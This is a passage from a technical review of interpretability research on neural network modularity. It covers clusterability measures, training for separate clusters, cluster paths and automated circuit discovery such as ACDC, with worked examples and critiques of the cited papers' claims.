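Networks can also become clusterable while learning nothing general. Filan and colleagues trained networks on 3,000 images of random noise with random labels. All ten networks trained without dropout memorised the labels and were more clusterable than their shuffles, with an average n-cut of 8.75 against 9.15. They were about as clusterable as the corresponding networks trained on real digits, even though random labels offer no sensible subtasks to divide among the clusters. Networks that could not learn their random labels showed no such effect, so clustering seems to accompany learning of any kind, including memorisation.

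Another difficulty is that two networks with different weights can behave identically but have different n-cuts. If c in the six-node graph is a ReLU node, multiplying its incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 doesn't change the network's outputs, but it raises the n-cut of the split into {a, c, e} and {b, d, f} from 0.40 to 0.56. When Filan and colleagues trained with the eigenvalue penalty, they dealt with this by fixing the overall size of each hidden node's incoming weights and bias.

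They did find weak evidence that clusters can reflect the structure of a task. They placed two MNIST digits side by side and trained networks to give the last digit of their sum, so a network could process the two halves separately. In a control task, both halves showed the same digit and the network had to name it. After pruning, networks trained on sums had an n-cut of 8.46, compared with 9.18 for their shuffled copies, while the control networks had 8.92, compared with 9.04. With pictures of clothing instead of digits, the difference between the tasks was much smaller, and the control networks had the lower n-cut.

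### Testing what the clusters do

Whether a cluster has a function depends partly on what we mean by similar nodes. *Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) distinguishes similarity in how nodes respond to changes in the input from similarity in how changes to the nodes affect the output. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) tests clusters for both input responses and effects on the output. It calls a cluster important if the network performs much worse without it, and coherent if its nodes respond to related features.

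They formed clusters either from the weights or from correlations between activations, and divided each cluster by layer. They compared each piece with 19 random, equally sized groups of nodes from the same layer. To measure a piece's importance, they set all its incoming and outgoing weights to zero and recorded the fall in accuracy. To measure coherence, they checked whether this reduced accuracy on some categories more than others. They also optimised an image to activate the whole piece as strongly as possible, because nodes that one image can strongly activate together probably detect related things.

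Unusually many clusters were important, but the typical cluster was often no more important than a random group. Hod and colleagues compared clusters with random groups using an average effect score, where 1 means no difference. The score for importance ranged from 1.06 to 1.21 in VGG-16, depending on the clustering method, but from 0.68 to 0.96 in the VGG network trained on CIFAR-10. Ablating a typical cluster in the CIFAR-10 network therefore did less damage than ablating a random group.

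Clusters did not specialise in categories. In every network and with every clustering method tested, ablating a cluster affected the categories more evenly, on average, than ablating a random group did. The optimised images gave better results. Activation-based clusters in the CIFAR-10 network scored highest, at 1.33 and 1.38, partly because nodes that tend to activate together are likely to respond to the same image. Weight-based clusters in that network scored only 0.87 and 1.01. The evidence for weight-based clusters is more convincing in the ImageNet networks, where both methods scored between 1.04 and 1.10.

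Hod and colleagues designed these tests to run without human judgement and acknowledged that importance and coherence may be poor proxies for what people can understand. The tests are useful for choosing which groups of nodes to investigate first, but they don't show what a cluster does or how it relates to other clusters.

### Modules for moving left and right

In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) also identified what the clusters did, though in much smaller networks. They used reinforcement learning, which trains an agent through rewards, to produce policies for moving around a small grid. The agent had to reach a goal while avoiding obstacles, or find the correct one of two keys. Each policy network had two hidden layers of 32 nodes.

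Soligo and colleagues gave every node a position on a plane and penalised weights more heavily the farther apart the nodes they connected. During training, they periodically swapped nodes within a layer to reduce this penalty, then pruned the network. To find clusters, they started with the Louvain algorithm, which groups nodes so that more weight lies inside the groups than chance would predict. They merged neighbouring groups as long as this improved a combined score for agreement with activation-based clusters and for isolation, defined as

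isolation = weight inside the cluster / (weight inside + weight crossing its boundary)

In the six-node graph, {a, c, e} has 8 units of weight inside and 4 crossing, so its isolation is 8/12, or 0.67. The isolation of {a, b, c} is 5/15, or 0.33.

The clusters mostly controlled movement along one axis. The researchers switched off a cluster by replacing all its parameters with −50, then watched the agent for 10,000 episodes. Switching off one cluster in a three-dimensional grid reduced forward and backward moves by 83%, and switching off one in a key-finding network reduced up and down moves by 95%. With a weaker distance penalty, the clusters separated less cleanly. Switching off one reduced up and down moves by 91%, but switching off the other reduced left and right moves by only 42%.

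By the time clusters emerged, the agents' success rate had fallen by about 12% in the obstacle tasks and 0.8% in the key task. The networks also had 89% to 96.5% fewer parameters than networks trained without the penalty, so a reader would have far less to inspect even without the clusters. In the video game Pong, the same training produced only one cluster, but the researchers could see that the sparse network relied heavily on the opponent's position, a known flaw that leaves the agent vulnerable if the opponent changes tactics. They needed a small network to see this, but it did not have to be divided into parts. Soligo and colleagues suggested user studies as future work, so there is no evidence yet on how much small size or clustering helps other readers.

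### How many clusters to use

The Louvain algorithm determines the number of clusters, but spectral clustering requires the user to set it in advance. Using more clusters makes the parts smaller but puts more weight between them. Filan and colleagues tried several numbers of clusters on pruned MNIST networks trained without dropout, which had 1,818 nodes before pruning.

| Clusters | Average nodes per cluster, before pruning | N-cut | Outgoing share | Outgoing share of shuffled copies |
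|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 909 | 0.33 | 17% | 17% |
| 4 | 455 | 2.00 | 50% | 51% |
| 7 | 260 | 4.56 | 65% | 67% |
| 10 | 182 | 7.14 | 71% | 74% |
| 12 | 152 | 8.88 | 74% | 77% |

The raw n-cut can't be used to choose the number of clusters, because it is a sum over clusters and tends to grow with their number. The outgoing share isn't enough either. It is lowest for two clusters, but each would contain hundreds of nodes, and no network split in two had a lower n-cut than all its shuffled copies. If all the weights had the same size, a cut between the first and second hidden layers would give an n-cut of 0.34, almost exactly what Filan and colleagues measured. The two-way split may therefore do little more than separate early layers from late ones.

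Watanabe (2018), in *Interpreting Layered Neural Networks via Hierarchical Modular Representation*, argued that no criterion determines the best number of clusters, and that there is no mathematical formula for interpretability to provide one. Her method therefore produces a clustering for every possible number of clusters. It describes each hidden node by its correlations with the inputs and outputs, starts with each node in its own cluster, and repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters until only one remains. A reader can then begin with a few large clusters and split only those that seem worth examining in more detail.

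Watanabe tried this on a network trained to recognise MNIST digits, and examined the results for 4, 8 and 16 clusters. One of the four largest clusters responded to ink in the shape of a 6 and was associated with the answer "6". Another split into three clusters with different roles, one of which mainly affected the answers "5" and "6". A further split was less informative, because one of the two resulting clusters did almost the same thing as the cluster it came from and the other correlated only weakly with every answer.

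## Effective circuit size and the number of clusters a prediction needs

Hod and colleagues looked for clusters, or groups of nodes, after training had finished. A researcher can also choose the clusters beforehand and train the network to keep them apart. Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024), in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability*, did this with small image networks and reported that it made them easier to interpret. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, extended the tests to language models, ran more of them on ordinary networks as well, and withdrew part of that claim. Both papers measure how much of a network a single prediction uses, in parameters or in clusters.

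### Rewarding separate clusters

The weights between two layers form a table with a row for each sending node and a column for each receiving node. Once every node belongs to a cluster, the clusterability C is the share of squared weight that stays inside clusters:

C = sum of squared weights between nodes in the same cluster / sum of all squared weights

In the example below, inputs 1 and 2 and outputs 1 and 2 form one cluster, and the other four nodes form the second.

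| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 3 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Input 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Input 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Input 4 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 2 |

The weights inside the first cluster are 3, −1, 2 and 2, and their squares add up to 18. The squared weights inside the second cluster also add up to 18. The squares of the four weights between the clusters add up to 4, so C = 36/40 = 0.9.

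The 2024 formula, as printed, adds up the signed weights. The crossing weights here are 1, −1, 1 and −1, which cancel, so that formula gives 10/10 = 1, a perfect score for two clusters that are connected. Squaring the weights prevents this cancellation. It also penalises large weights more heavily, as Golechha and colleagues intended. If one crossing weight of 4 replaced the four of size 1, C would fall to 36/52, or 0.69. A reader might well prefer that layer, because it has one connection between the clusters to follow instead of four.

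Ordinary training lowers the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the network gives the right answer a lower probability. The new training objective subtracts a reward for clusterability:

loss = cross-entropy − λ × C

λ sets how strongly the loss favors clusterability. (Another formula in the paper adds the clusterability term, which works only if the term stands for the negative of C.) The paper reports results for λ = 40 and describes them as stable across other values. At λ = 40 the incentive is strong, since raising C from 0.25 to 0.99 in one layer lowers the loss by about 30, whereas a network that guesses evenly among ten categories has a cross-entropy of only 2.3. Because C is a share, the network can't raise it by scaling all its weights together.

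The researchers first chose the clusters with a form of spectral clustering, but its slight initial advantage disappeared during training. They therefore divided each layer into equal blocks of neighbouring nodes, usually using four blocks, a number they call arbitrary. The order of nodes in a fully connected layer has no meaning before training, so these clusters don't correspond to any subtask that anyone has found in the network.

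### Before and after the reward

In an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, spectral clustering with two clusters gave a C of about 0.6. An arbitrary split into k equal clusters gives 1/k on average, so chance for two clusters is 0.5. Pythia-70m, a small language model, started with little separation and gained much more from the reward in two passes through the fine-tuning data.

| Clusters | Chance | Before fine-tuning | After |
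|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.601 | 0.983 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.240 | 0.966 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.211 | 0.963 |
| 6 | 0.167 | 0.161 | 0.955 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.120 | 0.946 |

These low scores are compatible with Filan and colleagues' finding that trained networks are often more clusterable than their shuffled copies, because the difference they found was reliable but small. They divided ten pruned MNIST networks trained with dropout into four clusters each, and all ten had a lower normalized cut than any of 320 shuffled copies. But 46% of the weight attached to a typical cluster led out of it, compared with 51% in the copies.

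The two measures also have different scales. Filan and colleagues' clusters can span several layers, whereas C applies to a single layer, where four equal clusters leave three-quarters of the weights running between clusters by chance. C also squares the weights, so the 4-by-4 example has a C of 0.9 even though, by the normalized cut, 20% of a cluster's weight leads out of it.

The 1/k baseline is also lenient. Even on shuffled weights, a split found by a search algorithm should usually score somewhat better than an arbitrary one, so part of the gap between 0.5 and 0.6 may not reflect anything the network learned.

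Separation reduced performance more in some models than in others. The small image networks in the 2024 paper reached a C of 0.99 and performed about as well as before. A one-layer transformer (the architecture behind most language models) learned to add numbers modulo 113 with every component fully clusterable. But on a set of chemistry questions, an ordinary version of Google's language model Gemma outperformed the modular one.

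### Circuit size for one label

Effective circuit size is the share of a model's parameters that remains after pruning for one label, such as "truck". Golechha and colleagues used automated circuit discovery, which removes connections that make little difference to performance, and counted the remaining weights. They did this for each of the ten labels in CIFAR-10 and MNIST, in an ordinary network and a clustered one.

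| | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in the whole network | 267,312 | 54,912 |
| Largest circuits, as a share of the network | about 1% | at most about 3.5% |
| Extra size of ordinary circuits, average | 61.25% | 37.5% |
| Extra size of ordinary circuits, range | 33.3% to 90.0% | 8.3% to 67.7% |

The weight totals follow from the published layer sizes, and the MNIST average is the mean of the ten published percentages. The ordinary network had the larger circuit for every label in both collections. By the same figures, clustering made circuits about 37% smaller on CIFAR-10 and 26% smaller on MNIST. The 61.25% figure is less precise than it looks. The percentages behind it look like ratios of small whole numbers, such as 13 to 8, which suggests they were calculated from rounded circuit sizes.

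About 2,700 weights make up 1% of the CIFAR-10 network. A 37% reduction would leave about 1,700, which is still far more than the 18 weights and 7 biases in the worksheet network that many of Slack and colleagues' participants got wrong. The figures also don't show how much a person would have to read to cover the whole network, because ten circuits of 1% each could cover between 1% and 10% of the weights, depending on how much they overlap.

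Some of the reduction in circuit size follows almost directly from the training objective. The clustered layer that Golechha and colleagues display joins 64 nodes to 64 others, so dividing it into four blocks puts 1,024 weights inside clusters and 3,072 between them. With a C of 0.99, those 3,072 weights hold 1% of the layer's squared weight, so most of them must be close to zero and easy to prune. They make up 1.1% of the CIFAR-10 network, the same share as the largest circuits, so this one layer could account for the difference in circuit size. A useful comparison would be an ordinary network in which the same number of weights, at random positions, had been driven toward zero. If its circuits shrank just as much, sparsity alone would explain the reduction.

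The clustered CIFAR-10 network scored above 95% on every label, but probably on its training images, since Filan and colleagues' much larger VGG networks scored at most 91% on new images. A circuit that gives the right answers on training images may partly consist of weights that memorise those images.

The claim that smaller circuits are easier for people to understand is an assumption. In 2024 Golechha and colleagues wrote that the smaller circuits made the clustered model easier to interpret, and the 2025 paper calls a reduction in circuit size a proxy for interpretability gains, but neither paper tested this with human readers. Smaller circuits help software that searches for circuits, because it has fewer connections to try. For a person, the remaining nodes are no more familiar, and in Lage and colleagues' experiments an unfamiliar concept slowed readers far more than an extra line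 did.

### One cluster on, one cluster off

Counting clusters instead of weights requires a test of what each cluster contributes. Golechha and colleagues used two kinds of ablation:

- In the "on" test they set the activations of every cluster but one to zero. If the network still gives the right answer, the remaining cluster is sufficient for that answer.
- In the "off" test they set one cluster's activations to zero and leave the others alone. If the answer becomes wrong, that cluster was necessary.

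In the clustered CIFAR-10 network, one cluster could recognise trucks by itself, and the other three together could not. A person who wanted to know how the network identifies trucks could start with that cluster. The 2024 paper presented results of this kind as evidence that training for modularity produces specialised clusters. The 2025 paper includes the same test on an ordinary network, whose clusters also specialised in particular labels. Gemma's clusters, tested on categories of chemistry problems, hardly specialised at all, with or without the reward. Training for clusterability separated the weights but did not make the clusters more specialised, at least for the tasks and cluster sizes tested.

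The researchers also counted clusters for individual predictions by GPT-2 small, which they had fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. According to the caption of an appendix figure, about 30% of samples in the ordinary model relied on all four clusters for a correct prediction, compared with about 1% in the modular model. The appendix explains the count differently, as the number of clusters that are *not* sufficient when left on alone. If the caption is right, a reader would have much less to inspect in the modular model.

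| Clusters that fail alone | What a correct prediction requires |
|---|---|
| 1 | Any one of three clusters |
| 2 | Either of two clusters |
| 3 | One particular cluster |
| 4 | At least two clusters together |

By this rule, the 30% are samples whose prediction no single cluster could make, though two clusters might have been enough for all of them. A count of 3 means that exactly one cluster can make the prediction alone. That is the best case for a reader who wants to find where the prediction comes from, yet the caption's wording would suggest that it needs three clusters. A count of 1 means that three clusters can each make the prediction alone, and this redundancy might come from the rest of the model. The figure shows separate results for five layers, and if the ablation affected only one layer at a time, the others could have supplied much of the answer. Switching off all four clusters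 in a layer would show how many predictions need none of them.

The "off" test is closer to the ordinary meaning of "relies on all four", because a sample can fail no matter which cluster is removed only if it needs every cluster. On this test, the two models differed by about 10 percentage points instead of 29.

The paper also gives two different accounts of these experiments. One caption says that one or two clusters can solve most samples in the modular model. If the numbers follow the appendix's rule, at least two of the four clusters could each predict a typical sample alone. But the introduction to the July 2025 version says that in both GPT-2 and Pythia, single clusters typically can't solve a sample alone, whether or not the model is modular. The 30% and 1% are therefore weak evidence that someone studying the modular model needs to inspect fewer clusters.

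### Products and sums of activation patterns

Golechha and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect modular networks to be simpler. As long as the same ReLU nodes are on, the network is a linear function of its input. The inputs that turn on the same nodes form a region with flat sides, called a polytope. A layer of n nodes has at most 2ⁿ on/off patterns, and the upper limit for a network is the product of the limits for its layers. They claim that if a layer consists of separate modules, its contribution to this limit is a sum over the modules instead of a product.

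Separating a layer into modules does not always reduce the number of regions as claimed. Take a layer of six ReLU nodes divided into two modules of three, each with up to 2³ = 8 patterns. Suppose each node receives one input of its own and switches on when that input exceeds 1. No connection crosses between the modules, but the six inputs can still be high or low in any combination, so all 8 × 8 = 64 patterns occur, rather than the claimed 8 + 8 = 16.

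The count of 16 better describes the reader's work. Someone can study the first module's eight patterns and then the second's eight, without looking at the 64 combinations, as long as the modules' results are only added together afterwards. If a later ReLU node takes input from both modules, whether it switches on can depend on the combination, so the reader has to consider the two together again. A layer of 64 nodes has up to 2⁶⁴ patterns, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Four modules of 16 nodes have up to 4 × 2¹⁶ = 262,144 between them, which is still far too many to read one by one.

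The final layer of the CIFAR-10 network adds up the four clusters' contributions to each label's score, so a person can read each cluster's effect on the output separately. The clusters' inputs can't be read separately, because each of the 64 nodes that feed the clustered layer can receive 4,096 values from the layer before, and all four clusters share those values. Golechha and colleagues note that modules several layers deep would require matching clusters in successive layers.

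Their second theoretical argument concerns features, the properties of the input that a network represents. A layer can represent more features than it has nodes if each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations and the directions are nearly perpendicular. The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that the number of such directions that fit grows at least exponentially with the number of nodes. Golechha and colleagues apply the lemma to each module separately, add up the results, and conclude that a modular layer has room for far fewer features. But the lemma gives only a lower bound on how many directions fit, so a smaller bound doesn't show that fewer features are present. The bound is also very weak for small layers. With 64 nodes and an allowed distortion of 0.5, the paper's version of the lemma guarantees only about 7 directions, although any such layer has 64 exactly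 perpendicular ones.

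## Counting the paths between activation clusters

ReLU networks typically have far fewer on/off patterns than the theoretical maximum, both before and during training, as *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) argued from theory and experiments. That can still be too many for a person to list, so another approach treats similar patterns as one. Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Cluster Paths*, sorted each layer's activations into a few groups and described every input by the sequence of groups it falls into.

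### Grouping inputs instead of neurons

Kroeger and Bindschaedler's method clusters inputs, not neurons. In a table of one layer's activations, with a row for each image and a column for each neuron, it groups the rows, whereas clustering neurons would group the columns.

Suppose a layer has two nodes and three images give the activations (9, 1), (8, 2) and (1, 7). With two clusters, k-means puts the first two images in one cluster, with its centre at (8.5, 1.5), and the third in the other. A new image with activations (7, 3) is closer to (8.5, 1.5) than to (1, 7), so it joins the first cluster. K-means uses both nodes' activations to place every image, so a reader can't tell from the cluster which node to inspect.

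Kroeger and Bindschaedler ran k-means separately on the activations of each chosen layer of a trained network. They skipped the earliest layers, which mostly detect simple image features, and used only some of the layers in a large network. An image that falls into cluster 2, then 5, then 1 has the path 2→5→1.

The idea of a path comes from *PathFinder* (İrsoy and Alpaydın, 2022), which grouped activations in an MNIST network into 30 clusters in one layer and 15 in the next. Four of the 450 possible paths accounted for 97.3% of the zeros, and they matched different ways of writing a zero. Most digits had two or three main paths. İrsoy and Alpaydın thought it safer to use too many clusters than too few, because too few would force different activations into the same group.

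### Path complexity and NPATH

Kroeger and Bindschaedler added a measure of the explanation's size, which they call path complexity and present as a measure of cognitive load. It is the product of the cluster counts over the chosen layers:

Ω = K₁ × K₂ × … × K_L

where K₁ is the number of clusters in the first chosen layer and L is the number of chosen layers. Four layers with 2, 2, 2 and 3 clusters give Ω = 24.

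The formula closely resembles the software metric introduced in Nejmeh's *NPATH* (1988). NPATH estimates the number of acyclic paths through a function, meaning routes that use no edge of the control-flow graph twice. It adds the counts for alternative branches and multiplies the counts for consecutive statements. A program with four consecutive choices among 2, 2, 2 and 3 options would have an NPATH of 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24, the same as Ω, but a cyclomatic complexity of only 6.

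The method parallels Nejmeh's and McCabe's work but does not borrow from it. Kroeger and Bindschaedler cite neither of them and describe their method as an extension of İrsoy and Alpaydın's.

The two metrics also have different purposes. Nejmeh wanted to measure how hard a function is to test, and any path may contain a bug, so a tester has reason to care about all of them. Checkstyle, a tool for checking Java code, quotes his limit of 200 paths per function, which he based on studies at AT&T Bell Laboratories. That limit doesn't measure how many paths a person can understand.

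A path count that suits testers can rank programs in the wrong order for readers. Two simple loops in a row have an NPATH of 4, while one loop inside another has an NPATH of 3. On Cognitive Complexity, a metric SonarSource designed with readers in mind, the loops in a row score 2 and the nested loops score 3, so the nested version ranks as harder.

NPATH isn't always an accurate count of paths either. *The ACPATH Metric* (Bagnara, Bagnara and colleagues, 2016) gives a short function with 8 paths for which Nejmeh's rules return 6. The rules add the number of routes through a compound condition to the number through the branches, when some of these numbers should be multiplied. Path complexity avoids this problem because a path takes exactly one cluster from each layer. But it counts every combination, including any that no input could produce.

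### Twenty-four possible paths and three common ones

Kroeger and Bindschaedler tested the method on a network deliberately trained to take a shortcut. They pasted a coloured patch onto each training image of a cat or dog from CIFAR-10, usually red for cats and blue for dogs. The network classified 96.5% of test images correctly when the patches followed the same pattern, but only 54% when the colours were random. It had learned to rely mostly on the patch instead of the animal.

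They then clustered the activations of 10,000 images in four layers, using two clusters for each of the first three layers and three for the last. They chose three for the last layer because a group of images that fitted neither colour rule kept appearing when they tried different numbers of clusters.

| Path | Images | Cats | Dogs | Patch colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0→1→1→1 | 4,578 | 52 | 4,526 | Blue on 4,576 |
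| 1→0→0→0 | 4,572 | 4,531 | 41 | Red on 4,567 |
| 1→0→0→2 | 847 | 416 | 431 | A mixture of colours |

Of the 10,000 images, 9,997 follow these paths. The other three can have used at most three more paths, so at least 18 of the 24 possible paths were empty. A reader who wants to know how the network usually decides can ignore the empty paths, so 24 overestimates how many they must inspect.

The number of clusters to label, 9, is closer but still too high. In each of the first three layers, the clusters separate the images with blue patches from the rest. Only the last layer also separates red from the other colours, so its cluster is enough to identify which of the three paths an image took. A reader could summarise nearly everything with the labels "blue", "red" and "other", but someone starting from the cluster numbers alone would have to look at the images to know which labels were redundant.

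The larger count matters more to someone who needs to know what the network might do with unfamiliar inputs, since a new image could take a path that no earlier image took. Kroeger and Bindschaedler treated rare paths as a warning that an image is unlike the training data. For this, they formed the clusters differently, from six summary statistics of each layer's activations. When set to accept 95% of familiar images, their detector wrongly accepted an average of 6% or 7% of unfamiliar ones across several sources.

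Similarly, Ammons and Larus observed in *Improving Data-flow Analysis with Path Profiles* that programs execute only a small fraction of their potential paths and spend most of their time on far fewer. They used this to focus a compiler's analysis on the most frequently executed paths, and a person inspecting cluster paths could prioritize them in the same way.

A more basic weakness of path complexity is that the researcher sets the cluster counts, so a network that had learned to recognise ears and whiskers would also score 24 with the same settings. The score would reflect something about the network only if everyone chose the counts by the same rule, such as using the fewest clusters that reproduce a fixed share of the network's answers.

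### What extra clusters add

Kroeger and Bindschaedler propose a rule of this general kind. They try different numbers of clusters and keep the smallest at which faithfulness levels off while path complexity grows only slightly. They measure faithfulness by training a random forest, a collection of decision trees whose predictions are combined by vote, to predict the network's answer from the path alone. The score is the share of images for which the forest's prediction matches the network's answer.

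They applied this to a network that sorts CelebA photographs of celebrities into bald, black, blond, brown and grey hair. They used four layers with five clusters each, then varied the number of clusters in the last layer. The counts in the middle columns of the table below follow from those settings.

| Clusters in last layer | Clusters to label | Path complexity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
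| 1 | 16 | 125 | 78% |
| 5 | 20 | 625 | 81% |
| 10 | 25 | 1,250 | 88% |
| 15 | 30 | 1,875 | about 90% |

A single cluster in the last layer carries no information, so the 78% comes entirely from the other three layers. Faithfulness hardly improved beyond 15 clusters. Kroeger and Bindschaedler warn that such gains require exponential growth in the number of paths, but the growth is exponential in the number of layers. Tripling the clusters in one layer only triples path complexity. Between the top and bottom rows of the table, path complexity rises fifteenfold while the number of labels doesn't quite double, so the extra inspection that the 12-point gain appears to require depends heavily on which count we use.

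It's also doubtful that those 12 points explain much. The last layer contains the network's scores for the five hair types, and its answer is the type with the highest score. Dividing these scores into finer groups brings the path closer to the answer without revealing any more about how the network got there. A path that ended in the predicted hair type would be perfectly faithful but explain nothing new. The 78% from the earlier layers better indicates what the path reveals about the process.

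Even that figure describes what a forest of 100 trees can extract from a path. A person reading the path would have to know which combinations of clusters lead to which answers, and nobody tested how well people could learn this.

### Paths through a vision transformer

With five clusters in each layer, the 10,000 CelebA images used 131 of the 625 possible paths. To test the method on a larger network, Kroeger and Bindschaedler applied it to a vision transformer that sorts ImageNet pictures into 1,000 categories, processing each picture as a series of small squares. Using 20 clusters in each of the 13 possible layers would have allowed more than 10¹⁶ paths, so they used four layers, with 20, 20, 20 and 100 clusters.

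| | Cats and dogs | CelebA hair | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 10,000 | 10,000 | 150,000 |
| Clusters to label | 9 | 20 | 160 |
| Possible paths | 24 | 625 | 800,000 |
| Observed paths | 4 to 6 | 131 | 28,712 |
| Share on the commonest paths | 3 paths: 99.97% | 40 paths: 93% | 1,000 paths: 47% |

The 150,000 images used 3.6% of the transformer's possible paths and could not have used more than 19%. If the images had fallen on paths at random, they would have used about 137,000 paths. They used about a fifth of that, so they do concentrate, though less than you would infer from the 3.6% alone.

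Kroeger and Bindschaedler's conclusion that a modest set of typical routes dominates the network's decisions is fair for the cat-and-dog network, but the transformer's 100 most common paths cover only 17% of the images. More than half of the images follow paths outside the top 1,000. Those paths average fewer than three images each, which is too few for a reader to learn much about what a path represents. Adding more images would probably increase the number of observed paths, so 28,712 isn't a fixed property of the network. Kroeger and Bindschaedler report no faithfulness score for the transformer, so we don't know how well its paths predict its answers.

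### The work of labelling

A cluster number is meaningless to a reader until someone has looked at the cluster's images and found what they have in common. For the hair network, Kroeger and Bindschaedler displayed up to 40 images per path and discussed six paths in detail. One path for grey hair contained men in formal suits, and another contained men and women in pictures with yellow and pink tints. One path for blond hair had warm, earth-coloured backgrounds and included several brown-haired people whom the network had classified as blond. These patterns suggest where to look for errors, but inspecting the 40 most common paths means looking at up to 1,600 photographs, and inspecting the top 1,000 paths of the transformer would mean looking at up to 40,000.

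For the transformer, Kroeger and Bindschaedler asked a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to suggest labels for the clusters. It compared groups of images whose paths differed in only one layer and named what set each group apart. In one comparison, its labels for first-layer clusters included "cool blue hues" and "brown wood tones". The method works without these labels, and Kroeger and Bindschaedler note that people could supply them instead.

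If a cluster had the same meaning on every path, 160 labels would be enough for the whole transformer. The published examples are mixed. Cluster 18 in the first layer was labelled "geometric patterns" in one comparison and "forms", "shapes" and "light" in another, and these labels agree reasonably well. But cluster 45 in the last layer was labelled "furniture and fixtures" for images that took one path, and "urban", "transportation" and "community interactions" for images that took another. The last layer has only 100 clusters for 1,000 categories, so it has to group unlike things together. When a label depends on the rest of the path, the number of items a reader must inspect rises from 160 clusters towards thousands of paths.

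Small changes to an image can also change its path without changing the answer. Kroeger and Bindschaedler slightly rotated, shifted and resized the CelebA photographs. Under the strongest combination of these changes, the network gave the same answer for 90% of the photographs, but only 77% of the cluster assignments stayed the same. They see this as an early warning that the network's internal processing has shifted. Two nearly identical photographs with the same answer may therefore have different explanations.

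### Correlation and the missing readers

Cluster paths show which images a network treats alike, but not what causes its answers. The men in the grey-hair path wear suits, which may have influenced the network or may just be common among grey-haired celebrities. Testing this would require changing the clothes while keeping the hair the same. In the cat-and-dog experiment, the causal evidence was that accuracy collapsed when the patch colours were randomised. Kroeger and Bindschaedler acknowledge that their paths are statistical correlations and recommend using them alongside other methods.

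They ran no study with people. To support their claim that more paths make a model harder to simulate, they cite *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), which tested people on lists of rules, not cluster paths. In the related experiments described earlier, Lage and colleagues found that new concepts slowed readers more than extra length did. Each cluster is a new concept to its reader, so if this result carries over to cluster paths at all, the number of clusters should matter, but the result doesn't support multiplying the counts. A direct test could keep the number of clusters the same and vary the number of paths. For example, 12 clusters arranged as 6 and 6 allow 36 paths, while 12 arranged as 3, 3, 3 and 3 allow 81. The second arrangement also has more steps to follow, so the experimenters would need to separate the effect of length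 from that of the number of paths.

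## Counting nodes and edges in extracted circuits

Researchers can extract a circuit to find and count the parts of a network that produce its answers, which cluster paths don't identify. Golechha and colleagues did this to measure effective circuit size. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated a search that researchers had been doing by hand.

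### Removing edges and checking the output

The researcher begins the search by picking a behaviour and prompts that produce it, then picks the unit that will count as a node. In a transformer, a node might be an attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text), a whole layer of neurons or a single neuron.

One of Conmy and colleagues' examples is how GPT-2 small handles years. Given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", the model continues with a number above 17. To remove an edge, they replace the value it carries with the value it would carry on a corrupted prompt, one that doesn't favour particular endings. Their algorithm, ACDC, works backwards from the output:

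1. Start with the whole graph and go to the output node.
2. Replace the value on one incoming edge and compare the new output probabilities with the full model's. The comparison uses KL divergence, which is zero for identical probabilities and grows as they move apart.
3. If the divergence rises by less than a chosen threshold, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise put it back.
4. Do the same for the node's other incoming edges, then for every earlier node.

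For the task with years, ACDC kept 68 of 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

The worksheet network is small enough that we can follow the steps ourselves. The prompt is a = 50 and the corrupted prompt is a = −50, with b = 0 in both. The network outputs Yes for the first, with a probability of almost exactly 1, and No for the second. For simplicity, we remove an edge if the probability of Yes falls by less than 0.01.

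We can remove the edge from l to the output, because k alone keeps the output's total at 110.8. We must then keep the edge from k to the output, because the total drops to −4.78 without it. Of k's incoming edges, we can remove the one from g but must keep those from f and h, along with the edges from a to f and from a to h. That leaves 5 of the 18 edges. If we test k before l, we get a different circuit of five edges that runs through l, because either node can produce a Yes without the other. Conmy and colleagues also found a case where the testing order affected the result.

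Some researchers replace activations with zero instead of a corrupted value. The table shows what that does to the count, again testing l first.

| Replacement value | Edges left, threshold 0.01 | Edges left, threshold 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Value when a = −50 | 5 | 5 |
| Zero | 3 | 1 |

The edge from f to k lets f suppress k when a is negative. With zeros, this edge seems useless because f is already 0 when a = 50. Without it, k's bias is enough to produce a Yes, so both of the smaller circuits answer Yes to every input. They are easier to read than the five-edge circuit, but they are wrong about half of what the network does.

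Replacing activations with zeros sometimes works better than replacing them with corrupted values. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two tiny transformers that implement known algorithms. It recovered the exact circuits with zeros, at any threshold, but performed poorly with corrupted values.

### How edge count became a score

Conmy and colleagues counted edges to check for irrelevant parts. A circuit that has few edges and still closely reproduces the model's output is less likely to include parts the behaviour doesn't need. This is a reason to prefer the smaller of two accounts of the same model, whether or not people find it easier to understand.

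Nainani (2024), in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, used the same count but justified it on the grounds that "a smaller graph is easier to interpret". Brain-inspired modular training penalises long connections between neurons, much like the method Soligo and colleagues later used. Nainani trained MNIST networks in five ways and looked for circuits that detect circles (which distinguish an 8 from a 3) and straight lines. Three of the five appear below. The output gap is the average difference between the circuit's raw output scores and the full network's.

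| Training | Connections left, circles / lines | Output gap, circles / lines | Search time in seconds, circles / lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-inspired | 1.4% / 1.6% | 1.27 / 1.33 | 93.8 / 84.5 |
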